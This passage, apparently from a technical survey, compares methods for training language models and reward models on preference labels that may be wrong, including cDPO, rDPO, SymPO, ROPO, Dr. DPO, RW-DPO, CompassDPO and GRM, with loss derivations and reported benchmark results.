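These differences affect how easily a student copies the errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students had more trouble fitting a small model's mistakes, and in their early experiments, errors that were harder to imitate led to better students. Human errors may be much easier to imitate, because pretraining data consist largely of human writing and a large model can probably predict what people like to hear. Burns and colleagues warn that copying the supervisor may therefore be a smaller problem in their experiments than with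 human supervisors.

They also point out that today's student models were trained on plenty of text by people who can do the tasks, so the labels only have to bring out skills that their training text already demonstrates. A model with abilities beyond any human's would have no such examples of them, and its knowledge might be harder to bring out with flawed labels.

Human errors can also be harder to detect. When a student copies a small model's mistake on a preference pair, the mistake is scored as wrong because the test labels come from people or a larger model. When people label both the training and the test data, a student can get credit for copying their mistakes, as with the uncorrected database queries in BIRD. Le and colleagues' original labels may contain mistakes repeated across the training and test data, and the 1-point drop from weak labels wouldn't include their effect.

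Burns and colleagues suggest using labels from young schoolchildren in future experiments. Their mistakes would be human ones, and adults could check them.

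## Comparisons of methods for learning from noisy labels

Developers who suspect that many of their preference labels are wrong can rarely afford to relabel them. Earlier sections covered alternatives such as filtering, reward corrections, ensembles, RAVEN, ANCHOR, early stopping and inoculation prompting. Most of the methods below leave the preference data unchanged and change the loss on each pair.

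Let m be the margin by which the model favours the answer labelled better. For a reward model, m is the difference between the two answers' scores, and for DPO it is the expression inside σ in its loss. The ordinary loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), and the loss on the opposite label is ℓ(−m).

### Correcting for a known noise rate

Label smoothing trains on both labels at once. If e is the assumed noise rate, the loss is

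(1 − e)ℓ(m) + eℓ(−m)

With e at 0.2, the smoothed loss is lowest when σ(m) is 0.8, a margin of 1.39. Smoothing therefore stops the model from becoming extremely confident about any single label, right or wrong, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin widens. The DPO version is called cDPO.

Smoothing acts like a second round of random flips instead of undoing the first, because flips at rate e turn the average loss into the same mixture that smoothing produces. Data with 20% flips and 20% smoothing have the same average loss as data with 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% flips and no smoothing, so the right answer still leads, but by a smaller margin.

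Another method, rDPO, works in the opposite direction. It looks for a loss aℓ(m) + bℓ(−m) whose average over the flips equals the loss on the correct label. Let m now be the margin in favour of the right answer. With probability 1 − e the label is right and the loss is aℓ(m) + bℓ(−m). With probability e it is wrong and the loss is aℓ(−m) + bℓ(m). The average equals ℓ(m) if

(1 − e)a + eb = 1 and ea + (1 − e)b = 0

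The solution is a = (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) and b = −e/(1 − 2e), so the corrected loss for a pair, with m again measured in the label's favour, is

[(1 − e)ℓ(m) − eℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2 and a margin of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.313 if the label is correct and 1.313 if it is wrong. The corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313)/0.6, or about −0.02, for a correct label and 1.65 for a wrong one. The average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

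The negative value is a warning sign, because this loss has no lower limit. At a margin of 10 it is −3.3, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. When a model treats similar pairs alike, the wrong labels among them limit the margin. A model that can fit each label separately can lower the loss indefinitely by widening every margin, including those on wrong labels. Higher noise rates make this worse because the formula multiplies the two losses by larger factors, 3 and −2 at e = 0.4, so small differences between pairs have large effects.

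The developer also has to know the noise rate. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the average loss is the same as for data with 12.5% of the labels flipped. Assuming 30% is riskier because the average loss becomes 1.25ℓ(m) − 0.25ℓ(−m), which has no lower bound even with unlimited data, at least for pairs on which careful annotators would all agree.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared DPO with rDPO and cDPO, giving the latter two the true noise rate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. A reward model then compared each trained model's answers with those of a DPO model trained on unflipped labels. With 30% flips, DPO won 34.5% of comparisons, rDPO 40.0% and cDPO 29.9%. The poor result for cDPO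 fits the calculation above, since 30% smoothing on top of 30% flips gives the same average loss as 42% flips without smoothing.

### Losses that don't need the noise rate

Some losses tolerate random flips at any rate below one half. They are symmetric, meaning that ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) always equals the same constant K. If a share e of labels flips, the average loss is

(1 − e)ℓ(m) + e(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(m) + eK

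For some losses, the values at margins m and −m always add up to the same constant. With these losses, flipping every label with the same probability, below one half, only rescales the expected loss and adds a constant, so the best model is the same as with clean labels. One example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), which is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.73 at −1, adding up to 1.

The sigmoid loss also changes how much each pair affects training. In the bleach example from the opening section, DPO gave the correct label a weight of 0.26 and would have given a flipped one 0.74. The sigmoid loss gives either label a weight of 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.19. As the model becomes more confident in its ranking, the weight of a label that contradicts it falls towards zero, even if the label is correct.

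Another drawback is that symmetric losses discard the strength of a preference. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer, the ordinary loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, but the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin widens, just as it would if all annotators agreed. Where annotators' tastes differ, this would make a model favour the majority even more strongly.

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a symmetric loss in DPO and call the method SymPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one epoch on 20,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with reference answers from the same dataset. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, SymPO with the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 82.1% on HH-RLHF and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, compared with 79.6% and 55.5%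 for DPO. rDPO was given the true noise rate, but its win rates were within 0.3 points of DPO's on both datasets.

The sigmoid loss had a much larger advantage in a test where the network had to pick the larger of two handwritten digits. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 68.8% with the sigmoid loss and 58.3% with the ordinary loss. That network trained for a hundred epochs, which gave it far more opportunity to memorise wrong labels. But symmetry alone doesn't guarantee good results. Another symmetric loss, 1 − m, reached only 77.7% on clean digits, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary loss.

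Nishimori and colleagues also claim that their method protects against one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. But their proof requires error rates below one half in both directions, and an annotator who always picks GPT-4 mislabels every pair in which GPT-3 did better. A model can learn this preference by recognising GPT-4's style. The paper leaves errors that depend on an example's content to future work.

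*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the sigmoid loss with the DPO loss, giving the sigmoid loss 14 times the weight. It keeps some of the DPO loss partly because its softer preferences may avoid discrimination against minorities. During training, ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To avoid losing those questions, it has the model write new answers to them, treats each new answer as worse than the original ones, and adds back the pair with the lowest loss.

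With 40% of the labels flipped in the summarisation dataset TL;DR, Mistral-7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 75.8% of the time after ROPO and 49.6% after DPO. ROPO also led without flips, at 79.0% against 63.0%. For models trained on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, ROPO's loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding rewritten pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%. In these figures the loss contributed about twice as much as filtering, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part.

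Liang and colleagues tested models trained on UltraFeedback, and others trained on a second dialogue dataset, on prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. They don't present this as an out-of-domain test, but the prompts come from a different source than the training data. With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO beat DPO by 5.0 to 12.7 points, and rDPO beat DPO by 0.5 to 5.2. Liang and colleagues report no matching test on held-out prompts from the training datasets.

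### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replaces the average DPO loss with

−β′ log E[exp(−ℓ(m)/β′)]

where the average E runs over the training pairs. Its gradient multiplies each pair's usual weight by exp(−ℓ(m)/β′), divided by the average of that quantity. Suppose the model gives one label a probability of 90% and another 37%. With β′ at 1, the default, the multipliers are about 1.42 and 0.58. With β′ at 0.1 they are close to 2 and 0, so the second pair hardly counts.

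At the default setting, Dr. DPO is closely related to SymPO. Since exp(−ℓ(m)) equals σ(m), the loss becomes −log E[σ(m)], and the model that minimises it over a whole dataset also minimises the average sigmoid loss. Training on small batches changes only the weight each batch gets.

The table gives the accuracy of Pythia-2.8B on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, as Wu and colleagues report it.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
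|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 62.3% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points and Dr. DPO's by 7.4. DPO lost 62% of its above-chance accuracy, and Dr. DPO lost 46%. Most of Dr. DPO's lead over DPO at 40% was also present when no labels were flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead without flips to errors in the original labels, which is plausible for HH-RLHF.

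The win rates are harder to believe. GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 56.7% of the time when no labels were flipped and 61.7% when 40% were. Reversing correct labels shouldn't improve a model, so something other than label quality must have affected the scores. At 40% flips, Dr. DPO led DPO by 12.7 points, whereas SymPO's nearly equivalent loss led DPO by 2.5 points on the same dataset. The two papers used different models, judges and reference answers, which evidently matter more than the small difference between the losses.

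Wu and colleagues also compared the models on MT-Bench, whose questions are unlike those in HH-RLHF. Dr. DPO did better than DPO both with no labels flipped and with 40% flipped. This is one of the few out-of-domain tests of models trained on flipped labels, but the paper reports the results only in a chart.

### Finding the wrong labels

A method that could identify the wrong labels would not have to distrust the rest. Luo and colleagues show that this is often impossible. Suppose the true margin of a pair is d, and its label is as likely to have been reversed as not. Even someone who knew d would misjudge whether a reversal had happened with probability at least

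1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

That is 1.8% for a margin of 4 and 45% for a margin of 0.2, which is hardly better than guessing. So only more annotations can show whether a label on a close pair is wrong.

Their own method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1. If the model gives the label a probability of p, the method replaces p with

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at 0 the label is reversed. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's predictions contradict the label strongly enough.

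In simulations with a linear model, the angle between the learned and true weights determines how well the model ranks pairs. With random flips, RW-DPO closed only about 2% of the gap in angle between DPO on noisy labels and training on correct labels. When flips depended on a feature of the example, it closed about 6%. When 5 or 10% of labels were flipped, all on clear-cut pairs, it closed about 80%. These results closely follow the theoretical limit and suggest that such methods help little with the errors careful annotators make on close calls.

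In the language model, RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the correct ones. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rate against DPO trained on unflipped labels was still 55.1%. PLC-DPO, the label-correction method, did about as well, with 54.0%, but it applied its corrections to right and wrong labels at the same rate, so it was no better than chance at finding the flips. Both methods also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues flipped no labels. Much of their advantage must therefore come from something other than identifying wrong labels.

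### External safety tests

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on unfamiliar safety benchmarks. The paper's own method limits the influence of individual pairs in two ways. After the first 30% of training, it takes the pairs in each batch whose labels the model contradicts most strongly and mixes in the loss on the opposite label. It also reduces the highest losses in the batch towards a threshold. When each part was tested alone, limiting high losses helped more than mixing in opposite labels.

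The models learned from safety preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF, with no labels flipped. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts to which a model gave an unsafe answer, so lower is better. The in-domain figures average the results from two judge models, and the out-of-domain figures average the results from the same judges over four benchmarks: Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench, HH-RLHF and Salad Bench.

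| Method | Llama-3-8B, in domain | Llama-3-8B, out of domain | Qwen2.5-7B, in domain | Qwen2.5-7B, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.5% | 22.0% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| cDPO | 30.7% | 31.7% | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| rDPO | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| CompassDPO | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The improvements carried over almost completely to the unfamiliar benchmarks, but they are too large to be the result of correcting labels. Pan and colleagues' audit flagged only 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, and even if it missed many errors, there would be little noise to remove.

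The methods may differ mainly in how hard they push the model towards safe answers. Label smoothing, which stops at a fixed margin, did worst, and rDPO, which keeps widening margins, did far better than DPO. Tuning β separately for each method would help test this. This difference may not explain every result for Dr. DPO, since Wu and colleagues found that their model moved slightly less from its starting point than the DPO model did. A rate near zero can also mean that a model refuses too many harmless requests, a problem that Liu and colleagues acknowledge CompassDPO does not specifically address.

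They also flipped labels, using the smaller Pythia-2.8B and testing on held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. According to one judge, flipping 30% of the labels raised the attack success rate from 57.1% to 69.1% for DPO, from 17.0% to 32.0% for Dr. DPO and from 13.0% to 22.1% for CompassDPO. The increase was larger in percentage points for Dr. DPO than for DPO, though Dr. DPO remained much safer. Without any flips, switching from DPO to Dr. DPO lowered the rate by 40 points, more than three times the increase that flips caused for DPO.

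### Preserving what the model knew

The method of Yang and colleagues, called GRM, makes no assumption about noise. A reward model usually replaces the part of a language model that predicts text with a new part that produces a score. The new part starts with random weights, and adjusting the rest of the model to it can distort features learned in pretraining. GRM keeps both parts, which share the same hidden states, and trains them together with the loss

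(1 − α)L_reward + αL_text

In the version that worked most reliably, L_text rewards the model for making the chosen answer more probable. A flipped label therefore affects this term too, by training the model to write the worse answer. This may do little harm, since the term is meant to preserve the model's ability to write, and most rejected answers are still fluent.

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on Unified-Feedback, without adding noise. Each cell gives accuracy with 400,000 training pairs, then with 40,000.

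| Reward model | In domain | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1%, 68.8% | 73.4%, 70.3% | 71.2%, 69.1% |
| Label smoothing | 71.5%, 68.5% | 72.1%, 68.8% | 71.2%, 71.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8%, 69.9% | 76.8%, 72.2% | 73.7%, 71.1% |
| GRM | 73.2%, 71.5% | 79.8%, 78.7% | 73.4%, 73.0% |

With 400,000 pairs, GRM gained 1.1 points in domain and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment, so a developer who tested only in domain would have missed most of its benefit. Label smoothing lowered both scores and left a third unchanged. On RewardBench, its effect ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 3.9, depending on the model and the amount of data. Freezing the pretrained features gave an in-domain accuracy of only about 64%, so reward model training needs to change them, within limits.

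In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true standard to label 20,000 pairs, then flipped 25% of the labels. They trained small reward models on these noisy labels and optimised a language model against them, both by picking the best of up to 405 answers and with PPO. Most of the reward models other than GRM showed worse overoptimisation than they had without flips. With GRM, the true score rose from zero to a peak above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards.

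This is good evidence that GRM helps when optimisation moves the answers away from the training data. However, the prompts still came from the same collection, and the test did not measure accuracy on unfamiliar preferences. Duan and colleagues' results for GRM with flipped labels are too uncertain to fill this gap.

### Gains by method

The table shows gains in percentage points over DPO, except for GRM, which is compared with a standard reward model. The columns with flips use win rates at the highest flip rate in each study, which was 30 or 40%. "Safety" means the reduction in attack success on the four external benchmarks, first for Llama and then for Qwen. The studies used different judges and opponents, so small differences between rows mean little. A dash means that the papers' main results give no figure for that combination.

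| Method | Noise assumption | In domain, with flips | Out of domain, no added flips | Out of domain, with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Random flips at an assumed rate | −4.6 to +7.8 | −9.7, −6.5 (safety) | −23.8 to +3.5 (AlpacaEval) |
| rDPO | Random flips at a known rate | −0.3 to +10.8 | +18.8, +12.1 (safety) | +0.5 to +5.2 (AlpacaEval) |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | Random flips below 50% | +2.5 (HH-RLHF), +5.2 (UltraFeedback) | — | — |
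| ROPO | Random flips below 50% | +26.2, +44.0 (TL;DR, two models) | +0.5 to +8.4 (AlpacaEval) | +5.0 to +12.7 (AlpacaEval) |
| Dr. DPO | Wrong labels fit the model poorly | +11.1, +12.7 (two studies) | +20.5, +13.8 (safety) | Better on MT-Bench, chart only |
| CompassDPO | Wrong labels fit the model poorly | +13.3 | +20.6, +14.1 (safety) | — |
| RW-DPO | Most labels are reliable | +20.6 | — | — |
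| GRM | None | Higher true reward, chart only | +6.4 (HHH-Alignment), +2.2 (MT-Bench) | — |
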